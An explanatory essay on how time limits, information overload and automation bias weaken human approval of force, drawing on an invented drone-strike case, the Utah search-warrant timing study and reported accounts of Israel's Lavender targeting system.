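# Time Limits and Information Overload in Human Approval of Automated Force

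## What a review takes and what sets the time for it

Police forces, courts and armies often require a person to approve force before anyone uses it. A judge signs a warrant before officers break down a door, and a commander clears a target before a pilot releases a bomb. In older arrangements, another person made the case for force, working only as fast as people can gather facts and write them up. Software now generates some of those cases by matching names, images, phone records and locations against patterns. It can produce hundreds a day, but the person who must approve them still reads at human speed. How much that person can check depends on how much time they have and what someone has put on the screen.

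### An invented case

Suppose an army runs a program that searches drone video, intercepted phone calls and satellite pictures for buildings where an enemy may be storing rockets. The program flags a warehouse at the edge of a town. This is a recommendation, meaning a proposal to use force against a named person, place or object. A duty officer, called the approver, must consent before any aircraft may attack.

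The officer first sees a half-page summary with the coordinates, one photograph, a score of 87 out of 100 and a few lines of reasons: trucks at night, a call about "the delivery", and a match with an older target list. The full evidence file contains everything the army holds for or against the strike. In this case, that is forty minutes of video, six years of satellite pictures, and about 10,000 words of call transcripts and analysts' notes.

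One note, eleven days old, records that a bakery has rented the ground floor and that its vans load before dawn. The note is counter-evidence, material in the file that weighs against the recommendation, because it would explain the trucks and very likely the call. The program ranks material by its similarity to past rocket stores, and the note ranked too low to be included in the summary. An officer who read it would probably stop the strike, or at least ask for another look at the building.

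### The review time budget

The time an approver can give each recommendation is the review time budget, and it comes from a division:

minutes per recommendation = (approvers × usable minutes per approver) ÷ recommendations

Suppose the program produces 240 recommendations a day and the army has two officers to approve them. After handovers, briefings and meals, each officer has about six hours a day for reviews. Together they have about 720 minutes, which allows about 3 minutes for each recommendation, including the warehouse.

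*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Most adults read between 175 and 300. In three minutes, the officer can therefore read about 700 words at the average speed, or 525 to 900 across the usual range, if none of that time goes to thinking, looking at the photograph or recording a decision. Intercepts full of nicknames and half-finished sentences probably take longer to read than ordinary prose, and people reading in a second language are slower still.

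De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) warn in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, a study of how judges review search warrants, that skimming likely reduces comprehension substantially, especially of technical information and small details. A reviewer who skims could therefore miss the bakery.

Reading all 10,000 words would take 42 minutes, and watching the video would take another 40. If every file were that long, reading the text alone would take 168 hours of officer time a day, and the army would need 28 approvers instead of the two it has. Smaller changes to the arrangement would change the time budget as follows.

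| Arrangement | Time per recommendation | Words at 238 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers, 240 recommendations | 3 minutes | 714 |
| Both officers must approve every strike | 1.5 minutes | 357 |
| Four officers, one approval each | 6 minutes | 1,428 |
| Two officers, 60 recommendations | 12 minutes | 2,856 |
| Two officers, 1,000 recommendations | 43 seconds | 171 |

If a rule requires a second signature as a safeguard but adds no staff, officers have half as much time for each signature. The second review may still be worth having if the two officers check different things.

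The budget is also only an average. If the officers decide that one case in ten needs 15 minutes, those 24 cases take 360 minutes and leave 100 seconds for each of the other 216. Recommendations arrive unevenly. If 60 arrive in one hour and none can wait, the two officers working the whole hour can spend only two minutes on each, even if few arrive later in the day.

### Where the time limit comes from

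An incoming threat sets the strictest time limit on a review. An aircraft 50 kilometres from a ship, flying towards it at 250 metres a second, arrives in 200 seconds. A better radar might have given the crew more warning, but once the aircraft is on the screen, they can only choose how to use the time left.

A threat also reduces the attention available for a review. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician who runs the combat system and is also supposed to watch a display of cyber alerts. The technician's workload rises most steeply during self-defence, in crowded shallow water and in heavy manoeuvring, which leaves the least attention for the alerts in the same conditions where a real intrusion would do the most damage.

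Habit also affects how long a review takes. An approver who has seen thousands of similar cases settles into a pace and can keep to it even after the original reason for it is gone. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that Utah judges, whose median review of a search warrant application took about three minutes, spent hardly any longer on long applications than on short ones. One way to detect a habit is to check whether reviews slow down when the load drops. On a day with 60 recommendations, the two officers have 12 minutes for each; if they still approve in three, a shortage of time no longer explains their speed. This need not be laziness, since people learn from experience where to look and are right on most days. But they miss problems in the parts of a case they have stopped checking.

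The remaining source of time pressure is the institution, which sets quotas, deadlines and staffing. People there chose a program setting that yields 240 names or buildings a day and assigned two officers to review them. Auditors also work under time budgets, and Pietsch and Messier (2017) report that time pressure is one of the main causes of auditors signing off early or failing to test every item in a sample. They add that pressure can also improve judgment, depending on the amount of pressure and the task.

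The best-known dispute over time limits set by an institution concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza. One intelligence officer told Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, that they spent about 20 seconds on each target. Another, in a report recounted by The Conversation, described human review of every AI-generated target as "not feasible at all". The Israeli military responded that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Such a rule can be genuine and still require more time than the staffing allows.

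Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also uses the word "feasible." It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and lawyers widely treat the duty as binding even on states outside the treaty. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a 2026 missile strike, what counts as feasible depends on the operational setting, the time available and the resources at hand. A court or inquiry judging the warehouse strike would therefore have to ask how long the officer had and why. A building that will still be there tomorrow allows more checking than a missile in flight, and an army has a weaker excuse if it caused the shortage of time itself than if its enemy did.

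### More information, worse decisions

More time would help the officers, but even then not everything added to the file would be useful. Information overload is the point at which more information makes a decision worse, because the person can't process it all in the time available. Researchers usually draw the relationship as an upside-down U, with decision quality rising as people get more information, peaking, and then falling.

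Streufert's *Load Effects on the Use of Strategy in Motivated Personnel* describes an early line of experiments behind that curve. Groups played a simulation of complex decision making under uncertainty and received between 2 and 25 items of information in each half-hour period. Streufert measured strategic planning by counting how often a group made one decision to prepare for a different, later one and then carried out the later one. Across 20 groups, the average count peaked at 10 items, or one every three minutes, and was lower with fewer or more items. The total number of decisions and the number of responses that did not suit the task both tended to rise with the load, so a supervisor who judged the groups by output would have thought the overloaded ones were doing well.

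One item every three minutes is not necessarily a safe pace for approving strikes. Streufert's items were pieces of news in a running game, whereas an approver gets a new file each time, and planning ahead is a different skill from spotting a bad recommendation. The players were also keen to win, and load made considerably less difference in one study that deliberately lowered their motivation. Only the shape of the curve carries over, and only under some conditions. In an experiment on consumer choice, the upside-down U appeared when people worked under time pressure but not when they had time to spare. In experiments with accounting information, accuracy tended to be lower at high loads, with several exceptions.

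Relevant extra material can improve a decision until the reader has no capacity left for it, but irrelevant material takes effort from the start, because somebody has to read it to find out that it is irrelevant. In the warehouse case, adding the bakery note to the summary would help, but adding six years of satellite pictures might well hurt unless one of them showed the bakery moving in.

### Trusting the machine

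Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. An officer shows it when he sees a score of 87 and checks no further, or when he overlooks a clinic next door because the program drew no box around it. The second error is harder to guard against because there is no output for the officer to question.

Reliable software makes the problem worse in one respect, because it can make operators with several tasks at once less watchful. Conklin and colleagues report this effect in a review of earlier work on trust in automation, and say it grows under heavy load and when the machine's reliability stays constant. They use "complacency" and "automation deference" to mean much the same thing. Suppose the rocket-store program is right 95 times in 100. Of its 240 daily recommendations, 12 are wrong, so each officer sees six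 wrong ones and 114 good ones. An officer who approves everything will be right 95 per cent of the time and may never learn which six were wrong. This is rubber-stamp approval, meaning approval without any check that could have led to refusal, but from outside it looks like agreement with a very good program.

People can also stop believing the machine at all. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and judged 83 per cent of them to be false alarms. Analysts who see that many false alarms learn which kinds of alert to ignore. If an army responded to a bad strike by attaching a standard caution to every recommendation, its officers would probably learn to ignore the caution too. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating a submarine operator's workload from the vessel's depth, traffic and manoeuvres, and adjusting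 the flow of alerts to suit. Their proposal is still a design, and they present its central premise as a hypothesis to test.

### What to show the approver

The army can show the officer only a summary of the evidence or the whole file, and both cause problems for anyone designing the officer's screen. With only the summary, the officer can refuse only on instinct or because something in it looks odd, so the person or program that wrote it has in effect decided the case. The whole file takes 82 minutes to read and view, and the officer has three, so most of it will go unread even though the officer's signature will make it look as if someone read it.

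There are reasons to show the officer only a short summary and reasons to disclose the whole file. Intercepts may reveal a source whom the army has promised to protect, so it may be safer to keep them off a widely shared screen. A short summary also spares the reader irrelevant material, even one page of which does harm. But a file can be worth disclosing even if the officer rarely opens it. The officer can follow up a doubt, an inquiry can later establish what information the army had that day, and analysts have a reason to write more careful summaries if they know somebody might check the file. However, disclosure also shifts blame to the officer. If the bakery note was available on the officer's screen, the officer can be blamed for approving a strike on a bakery despite the warning, even if there was no time to find it.

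Staged disclosure, the obvious compromise, shows the officer a summary first and the full file on request. It works well for an officer who already has a doubt. An officer with 119 other cases to get through needs a reason to request the file, and in the warehouse case that reason appears only in the file. A line in the summary reading "bakery on ground floor, vans load before dawn" would take about two seconds to read, but whoever writes the summary would first have to recognise that those eight words, out of 10,000, are the ones that count against the strike.

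## Utah judges and 33,000 search warrants

The fullest record of how long approvers take comes from Utah, where an electronic filing system logged, to the second, when a judge opened each search warrant request and when the judge decided it. The timestamps cover about 33,500 requests, from routine blood tests to night raids. For most other approvals of force, the evidence on timing comes from a participant's memory, a leaked document or an inquiry after something has gone wrong.

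A search warrant is a judge's order that lets police enter private property, or take evidence from a person's phone or body, without consent. Officers can use force to carry it out. A no-knock warrant lets them break in without announcing themselves, usually because someone inside might destroy evidence or shoot. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a count of at least 81 civilians and 13 officers who died in forced-entry raids, including no-knock raids, in the United States between 2010 and 2016.

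Police officers wrote these requests, and no software picked the suspects or the addresses, so we can't use the Utah data to learn whether judges defer to machines. The data are still useful as a baseline for how fast people approve force when another person asks for it, against which we can compare fast approvals elsewhere before blaming a machine for them.

The judge has to find "probable cause", meaning good reason to think that someone committed a crime and that the search will turn up evidence of it. This standard is low. When a researcher asked 166 American judges in 1982 how certain they had to be, the average answer was just under 45 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 10 to 90. The judge also hears from only one side, because the person whose home or phone would be searched rarely knows about the request.

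The judge reads an affidavit, the officer's sworn statement of the case. It summarizes the recordings, photographs and informants' accounts, which remain with the police. The judge sees counter-evidence only if the officer includes it. Judges can contact the officer with questions before deciding, but they told the researchers that they rarely do.

### From template to signature

Utah launched its electronic filing system, e-Warrants, in 2008 to remove delay as an excuse for skipping a warrant. The state's Supreme Court had excused police for taking a driver's blood without one, because alcohol fades from the blood and getting a judge's signature in person took too long.

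An officer logs in and chooses a template, such as one for a blood draw, a GPS tracker or a general search. The template supplies the standard wording. The officer adds the place to search, the items sought, the facts of the case, and a passage about the officer's training and experience that people in the trade call the "hero statement". Some officers then ask a prosecutor to check the draft, which is common in some districts and occasional in others.

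When the officer submits the affidavit, the system alerts the on-call judge by email, pager or text message. The judge logs in and sees a queue of requests. A summary bar shows the warrant number, the police agency, the type of warrant, the officer's name and whether anyone has already viewed the affidavit. The bar does not describe the evidence, so the judge has to open the affidavit to learn why the police want to search.

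The clock starts when a judge opens a request and stops when the judge refuses it and gives a reason, or approves it and sends back the warrant. The system has already filled in most of the warrant from the officer's own text. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*, District Judge James Blanch described the last step as clicking a green thumbs-up or a red thumbs-down. He was on call for a week about every eight months and changed his ringtone to something like an "air raid siren" so that he wouldn't sleep through a request. He tried to answer within half an hour and said he could usually review the documents in five to ten minutes.

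Judges call this duty "Signing Week", although in some districts a shift lasts two weeks or a month. Besides search warrants, the judge reviews arrest warrants and protective orders, holds first court appearances for people under arrest, and makes early decisions on bail. Search warrant requests from officers across the state rose 58 per cent, from an average of 26.75 a day in 2017 to 42.20 a day in January 2020. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that phones and online accounts gave police more to search, that a few large companies now hold much of that data, and that electronic filing made warrants easier to request. A 2019 Utah law also required warrants for data held by phone, email and social media companies.

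### How long the reviews took

The researchers obtained the timestamps through a public-records request, which the state refused and then granted on appeal. They downloaded the affidavits by hand, because automated copying from the court database was banned, and matched them to the timestamps by warrant number. The data cover 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, submitted by more than 3,200 officers to about 120 judges.

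Half of the reviews took 3 minutes 3 seconds or less. A quarter took no more than 1 minute 41 seconds, and 3,684 reviews, about one in nine, took a minute or less. Approvals were faster than refusals, with a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds compared with 6 minutes 54 seconds for refusals.

De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that a strict legal check would make refusals faster than approvals, the opposite of what they found. A judge can refuse as soon as one required element is missing, but must find them all to approve. They infer that judges open an affidavit expecting to approve it and slow down when something looks wrong. That seems right, though typing may account for some of the extra time, since a judge who refuses must give a reason, while a judge who approves gets a prefilled form.

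Judges approved 93 per cent of requests on first submission and 98 per cent after officers revised and resubmitted some of them. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that these figures exclude requests that officers withdrew. Counting those lowers the rates to 90 and 97 per cent. The approval rate alone can't show whether judges rubber-stamped requests or carefully reviewed good ones.

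The differences between judges are more informative. In the same district, some judges approved almost everything while others approved less than 80 per cent, and the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Twenty judges had a median review time of two minutes or less. Over months of rotating shifts, judges should get roughly the same mix of easy and hard cases, so chance probably doesn't explain these gaps. However, several officers told the researchers that they hold requests back until a more favourable judge comes on duty, which would make the mix uneven. If officers save their weakest requests for the lenient judges, the true difference in strictness is larger than the difference in approval rates.

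Judging by the district figures, workload was probably not the main reason for the speed. Judges in the Third District, which includes Salt Lake City, handled about 16,000 requests over the period, or 15 a day. Ten minutes for each would have taken two and a half hours a day, spread around the clock and on top of everything else in Signing Week. Judges in the rural Seventh District handled 671, fewer than one a day, yet the median approval took around 2 minutes 50 seconds in both districts. Rural judges may have had other reasons to hurry, such as being interrupted in court or woken at night, but the number of requests can't explain their speed. Habit, or a shared sense of how long a warrant ought to take, fits the figures better.

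### Whether the judges read the affidavits

The finding that judges spent hardly any longer on long affidavits is based on a correlation of 0.069 between word count and review time, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo took the weak correlation as a sign that judges were reading the affidavits only perfunctorily.

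That figure probably makes the link look weaker than it was. The recorded review time includes any time a judge spends on a phone call or asleep after opening an affidavit, and one approved request stayed open for 43 hours. A few cases like that can hide a pattern in the rest. In a regression that controlled for the judge's background, the district, the time and the type of warrant, every 600 extra words went with about one extra minute of review. The researchers cite work that puts scanning a text for particular words at about the same speed.

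Their figures by type of crime also show longer reviews for longer documents. The last column below divides the median length by the median time, which gives a rough guide to pace rather than a measured reading speed.

| Crime named in the affidavit | Median length (words) | Median time to approve | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle, mostly drink-driving | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
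| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| All approved warrants | 979 | 2:50 | 346 |

Judges spent more time on the kinds of warrant that run longer, but that doesn't prove they read them. A judge who allowed two minutes for a drink-driving form and three and a half for anything else would produce much the same table without reading any affidavit to the end.

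Reading 346 words a minute is well above the average reader's 238, but lawyers and judges probably read legal text faster than most people, and they don't need to read all of it. About 188 words of a typical affidavit are standard wording from the template. The researchers trained a language model to pick out the part containing the facts and found that its median length was 465 words. Someone reading at average speed would finish that part in just under two minutes and have most of another minute to think and click. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed, or did not finish, at least half of the affidavits they approved. That is a safe conclusion about the complete documents, but it is much less clear that the typical judge skipped the facts.

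Judges who saw early results offered several innocent explanations for the quick approvals, and the researchers tested each by removing the relevant cases. Drink-driving warrants are short, repetitive and urgent, but without them the median approval time rose by only 21 seconds, to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Officers also file batches of nearly identical affidavits when a case has several suspects, so a judge who has read one can reasonably read the others quickly. The researchers compared every approved affidavit with every other and removed any that shared at least 90 per cent of its wording with another. The median fell slightly, to 2 minutes 38 seconds, whereas it would have risen if the duplicates had been pulling it down. A judge who has already refused a request may only need to check the correction, but counting only first submissions raised the median by just three seconds.

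The fastest reviews are harder to excuse than the typical ones. Judges approved 1,863 warrants in a minute or less, not counting drink-driving cases and resubmissions, with a median time of 43 seconds. These affidavits were as long as the rest, which suggests that judges weren't saving their quickest approvals for simple requests. The median affidavit had 1,008 words, of which 438 stated facts. Reading only those facts in 43 seconds would have meant reading about 610 words a minute, with no time left to make a decision.

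### What judges approved in under a minute

De Figueiredo and colleagues read 40 of these warrants, chosen at random. Some were short or consisted mostly of the hero statement, so a quick approval made sense. Others were dense. One affidavit used nearly 2,700 words to justify a no-knock raid at night, and a judge approved it in 46 seconds. Reading all of it in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute, some fifteen times the average.

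The judge may have just read a companion affidavit from the same investigation, which the timestamps wouldn't show, because the researchers had removed resubmissions from this group but not near-duplicates. Court officials gave The Salt Lake Tribune a similar explanation when it reported that a judge had spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before letting police search a massage parlour. The researchers themselves saw no apparent justification for reviewing detailed documents this quickly, and a missed detail can do the most harm in a no-knock raid.

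Another of the 40 shows how a mistake gets through. An officer wanted to search a phone for what seems to have been evidence of drug crimes. The officer, or possibly the software, listed "a rose gold iPhone" as the place to be searched and its messages and photos as the items to look for. Four sentences of facts at the end of the request named a person, presumably the suspect. The judge approved the request in 39 seconds and apparently let the system copy the officer's fields into the warrant. The warrant allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector but didn't name anyone, so on its face it would have covered anybody's phone that matched.

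The researchers accept that the mistake probably did no harm, since the officer presumably knew whose phone it was. But a warrant exists so that people don't have to rely on that presumption. The prefilled form made the error easy to let through, because the judge could approve it with a click but had to notice the error to correct it. If the judge had been required to type in the name and place, the gap would have been obvious.

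Slower approvals had faults too. In a separate random sample of 231 approved warrants, taken from reviews of all lengths, de Figueiredo and colleagues found several with weak or missing grounds. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA swabs from two people in the car, but the affidavit contained no clear reason why DNA would help. In another, officers had traced a child abuse video to one internet subscriber and got permission to search everyone living at the address. Most of the warrants seemed to meet the legal standard, and the researchers don't give an error rate. They also didn't compare fast and slow approvals case by case, so we can't tell from the samples how many errors another five minutes would have prevented.

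A case outside Utah shows which errors a longer review could catch. On 13 March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down Breonna Taylor's door with a battering ram. Her boyfriend, believing they were intruders, fired at them, and they shot back, killing Taylor. She wasn't a suspect in the investigation. The judge who approved the no-knock warrant for her home reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes, an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds each. That is only 26 seconds less than the median approval time in Utah.

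According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, later investigations showed that the officers behind the warrant had lied under oath. Reading more slowly doesn't expose a plausible lie, and the judge had no access to the evidence that would have contradicted it. The affidavit had another defect, though. It contained little or nothing to suggest that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, which police must show to justify entering without warning. A judge could have spotted that from the document alone. (A federal judge later ruled that the boyfriend's actions, and not the warrant, caused her death.)

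### The case for three minutes

Many lawyers, police officers and judges who saw the Utah results thought the system was working as it should. In their view, officers learn what judges require and seldom submit a hopeless request. They also considered the standard low, and said judges know where to find the important facts in an affidavit and can quickly recognize a sound one after reading a few hundred. In Proof Over Precedent's podcast interview *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), study co-author de Figueiredo recalled that the judges his team consulted were divided on whether three minutes was enough for the median warrant.

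The data can't refute this view, because nobody knows how long a proper review takes. To find out, a panel of experienced judges could read a sample of the same affidavits with no time limit, and their decisions could be compared with the originals. De Figueiredo and colleagues had no such benchmark. They also lacked the text of the requests that judges refused, because the state deletes those within weeks or months, so they couldn't compare the bad requests judges caught with the ones judges missed.

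The recorded times are meant to be upper limits on reading time, since they also include opening the file, editing the warrant, clicking through the final steps and any interruptions. However, some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded time would be too short. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that a restarted clock would probably leave no trace in the data they received.

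The claim about experience is the weak point in the benign view, because people get better with practice if they find out when they were wrong, and Utah's judges rarely do. When The Salt Lake Tribune asked about safeguards, the state court administrator said that a defence lawyer can challenge a warrant once a case reaches court. He added that such challenges are rare, and Blanch had seen two in six years. An older study of 7,500 cases in three other states found that courts threw out physical evidence in 0.69 per cent of them. The judge who hears a challenge is usually not the one who signed the warrant, so the judge who made the mistake may not learn of it even if the challenge succeeds. Judges are especially unlikely to hear again about searches that find nothing, which are the most likely to have been unjustified, because there is normally no prosecution and so nobody to bring a challenge.

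In the regression, each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less per review. Judges may be becoming more skilled or more careless, and without feedback they would struggle to tell which. De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend on reviews, and write that judges were shocked to hear that some lasted under a minute.

The Utah judiciary disputes the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out problems with the method and inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the authors chose not to make the corrections it suggested. It also said its own data showed that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

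The judiciary's figure of 12 minutes and the researchers' figure of three minutes are compatible because the first is an average and the second is a median. If a judge spends three minutes on each of nine warrants and leaves a tenth open for 93 minutes, the average is 12 minutes and the median is three. The study's average was nearly 23 minutes with all cases included and about 9 minutes without 17 extreme cases. The Salt Lake Tribune, using the same kind of timestamps from an earlier year, reported an average of about eight minutes, even though judges had approved nearly 60 per cent of the warrants in under three.

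So the judiciary's figure doesn't contradict the main finding. The judiciary's complaint about inaccurate data might, but its statement, as KSL quoted it, didn't identify the errors. The judiciary could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the median review time from its own records and the share of reviews that took less than a minute.

### Before electronic filing

A judge with a phone, a queue of warrants and a thumbs-up button seems more likely to rush than one with a police officer standing at the door. *The Search Warrant Process*, an older study by Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter, lets us check this against applications made in person. A member of the research team moved to an American city for three and a half months, and the team watched officers present 84 warrant applications to magistrates. The researchers gave the city the code name River City to protect the people involved.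 They also examined court records, mostly from 1980, there and in six other cities.

De Figueiredo and colleagues report that the magistrates in River City decided 65 per cent of the applications in about two and a half minutes or less. The median was 2 minutes 12 seconds, 51 seconds shorter than in Utah, where applications were filed electronically. About one in ten of the River City reviews took less than a minute, almost the same share as in Utah four decades later. The magistrates rejected fewer than one in ten applications.

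Eighty-four reviews in one city is a small sample, and the two studies measured slightly different things. In River City an observer timed meetings, while in Utah a computer timed how long each file stayed open. Applications in 1980 may also have been shorter. But magistrates who knew a researcher was watching had good reason to take more care than usual, so the ordinary pace in River City may have been even faster. The comparison can't rule out an effect of electronic filing on speed, but it does show that judges were approving warrants in two or three minutes long before they could do so electronically.

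Electronic filing more likely changed the number of requests. Van Duizend and colleagues found that police in the seven cities carried out the vast majority of searches without a warrant, usually with consent or during an arrest, and that officers commonly blamed the delay and inconvenience of applying for one. An officer who had to write up a case, find a magistrate and wait for a signature had a reason to save warrants for searches that seemed worth the trouble. With e-Warrants, the same officer can fill in a template and have an answer within the hour. More searches may now come before a judge, which benefits the people searched if the judge reads the affidavit.

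## Israel's Lavender system and the 20-second check

The Israeli military hasn't published timestamps for its approvals in Gaza, so outsiders can't analyse them as researchers did in Utah. The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer's account of his own work with a program called Lavender. Abraham reported it in April 2024 for +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. He drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and helped use AI to choose people to kill. He withheld their names and identified some by a letter, including B., who gave the 20-second figure.

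### From a few dozen names to 37,000

In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and it prepared each case slowly. An officer had to check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and find out where he lived and when he was home. Several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off on it, according to officers quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

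The army's earlier method worked for a few dozen names. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. It hadn't routinely tracked junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

According to the officers, Lavender learns what known militants have in common and looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be an active militant, and the army picks the score above which a person becomes a potential target. At its peak the program marked about 37,000 people, but the number depended on that threshold. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described this kind of machine in a 2021 book published under a pen name. His examples of suspicious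 features included changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these names by hand. They found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then authorised sweeping use of the system.

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, though the true number could be quite different. If the sample held 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The sample also covered only names above the threshold in force that day. Officers said they later lowered the threshold to get more targets, which added people with lower scores, and the share of errors among them was probably higher. Hamas also ran Gaza's police and civil defence, so if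 the checkers accepted a policeman as a correct match, more than 10 per cent of the names belonged to people who weren't fighters.

### What the officer checked

From then on, officers said, the army expected them to treat a Lavender match much like an order. They didn't have to check the raw intelligence or find out why the program had given someone a high score. B. said that at first they checked that the machine hadn't made a mistake, but later they confirmed only that the target was a man. The army assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one, so officers were evidently listening to recordings.

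An average reader reads about 80 words in 20 seconds, so officers would not have had time to read an evidence file even if they had opened one. B. said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

The officers described several kinds of mistake that Lavender made. The last column of the table is a guess at what evidence might have exposed each one.

| Person marked in error | Caught by listening for a man? | What might have exposed the error |
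|---|---|---|
| A woman | Yes | The same check |
| A militant's wife who now has his phone | Yes | The same check |
| A son, brother or other man who now has the phone | No | Older recordings of the militant's voice |
| A man with the same name and nickname as a militant | No | Address or family details |
| A policeman or civil defence worker with similar call patterns | No | His employer, or what he said on the calls |
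| A militant's male relative | No | What he said on the calls |

According to B., most of the mistakes happened because a phone had passed to another man. In those cases, hearing a man's voice would have seemed to confirm the target. The check gave officers no grounds for refusal once they had heard a man, so it amounted to rubber-stamp approval for every man on the list.

More steps followed before a strike. A tracking program called Where's Daddy? alerted an officer when a marked person entered his family home, and permission to strike still depended on examining how many civilians were likely to die. But according to the officers, these steps were carried out on the assumption that the man was a militant. They said the army had also set in advance how many civilians it could kill along with a junior militant, and that in the first weeks this number was as high as 15 or 20. The military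 denies this and says it assesses each strike individually. But if the target is actually the militant's brother, even a careful individual assessment will be wrong, because it will count the military benefit of killing a militant.

Some of the officers defended the method, including B., who said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. That is a reasonable worry about letting angry people choose targets, but a weak argument against letting them check a list, because a reviewer who can only remove names can't add anyone out of revenge.

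### What a longer check would have cost

Another officer argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, and that a junior militant isn't worth the manpower. Completing 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. In the table, each officer reviews for six hours a day, as in the warehouse example, and has 30 days to finish.

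| Time per name | Total hours | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 |
| 3 minutes, about the Utah median | 1,850 | 10 |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 | 34 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 206 |

In ten minutes an officer could read about 2,400 words or compare several recordings. Thirty-four officers is a small number for the Israeli army, whose targeting directorate alone has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. The reviewers would have needed good Arabic and knowledge of the intelligence, and people with those skills had plenty of other work in October 2023. Lavender's list also kept changing, so some names would have needed a second look, but doubling the staff to allow for this gives only 68 officers.

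The real total might have been lower, because 37,000 is the number of people Lavender marked at its peak. There is no public count of how many of them an officer reviewed or how many the air force bombed.

Lengthening each check from 20 seconds to ten minutes would have added about 5,960 hours of officers' time. Suppose 3,700 names were wrong and the longer check caught half of them. That would have been a little over three extra hours for each person removed from the list. If it caught only one in ten, it would have been about 16 hours. These catch rates are invented, but even 16 hours is a small amount of time to spend to avoid bombing the wrong man at home with his family.

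B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. If he did 60, at 20 seconds each, they took him 20 minutes in total. He presumably had other duties, but the number of checks doesn't explain why each had to be so short.

The army could reply that a militant left alive during a check may go on to kill its soldiers, which is a strong argument for the period after Israeli troops entered Gaza. But with enough reviewers to prevent a backlog, a ten-minute check would delay each strike by only ten minutes.

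### Pressure for more targets

The officers described constant demands for more names. "They really shouted at us," B. said. On days when nobody scored high enough, the army lowered the threshold for attack. When it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The names added by lowering the threshold rested on weaker evidence, so they should have had longer reviews.

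Politicians wanted more strikes too. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts an exchange first published by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the army's chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. If the account is accurate, Halevi said that target approval was limiting the bombing, and Netanyahu dismissed the concern. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, an average of more than 400 a day.

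Many of those targets were buildings, for which the army had another program, called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). Seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community spoke to +972 Magazine for its November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*. They said the Gospel could generate targets almost automatically and much faster than before. Israel's AI produced 100 bombing targets a day, according to a headline in The Conversation. At that rate, one officer who spent six hours a day on reviews would have had 3.6 minutes for each target.

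The commander of Unit 8200, one of the people behind these programs, complained in his 2021 book of a "human bottleneck" in finding new targets and in approving them. He also wrote that people would still make the actual decision to attack.

### The military's account

The Israeli military rejects the officers' description. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about militants. It also said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one.

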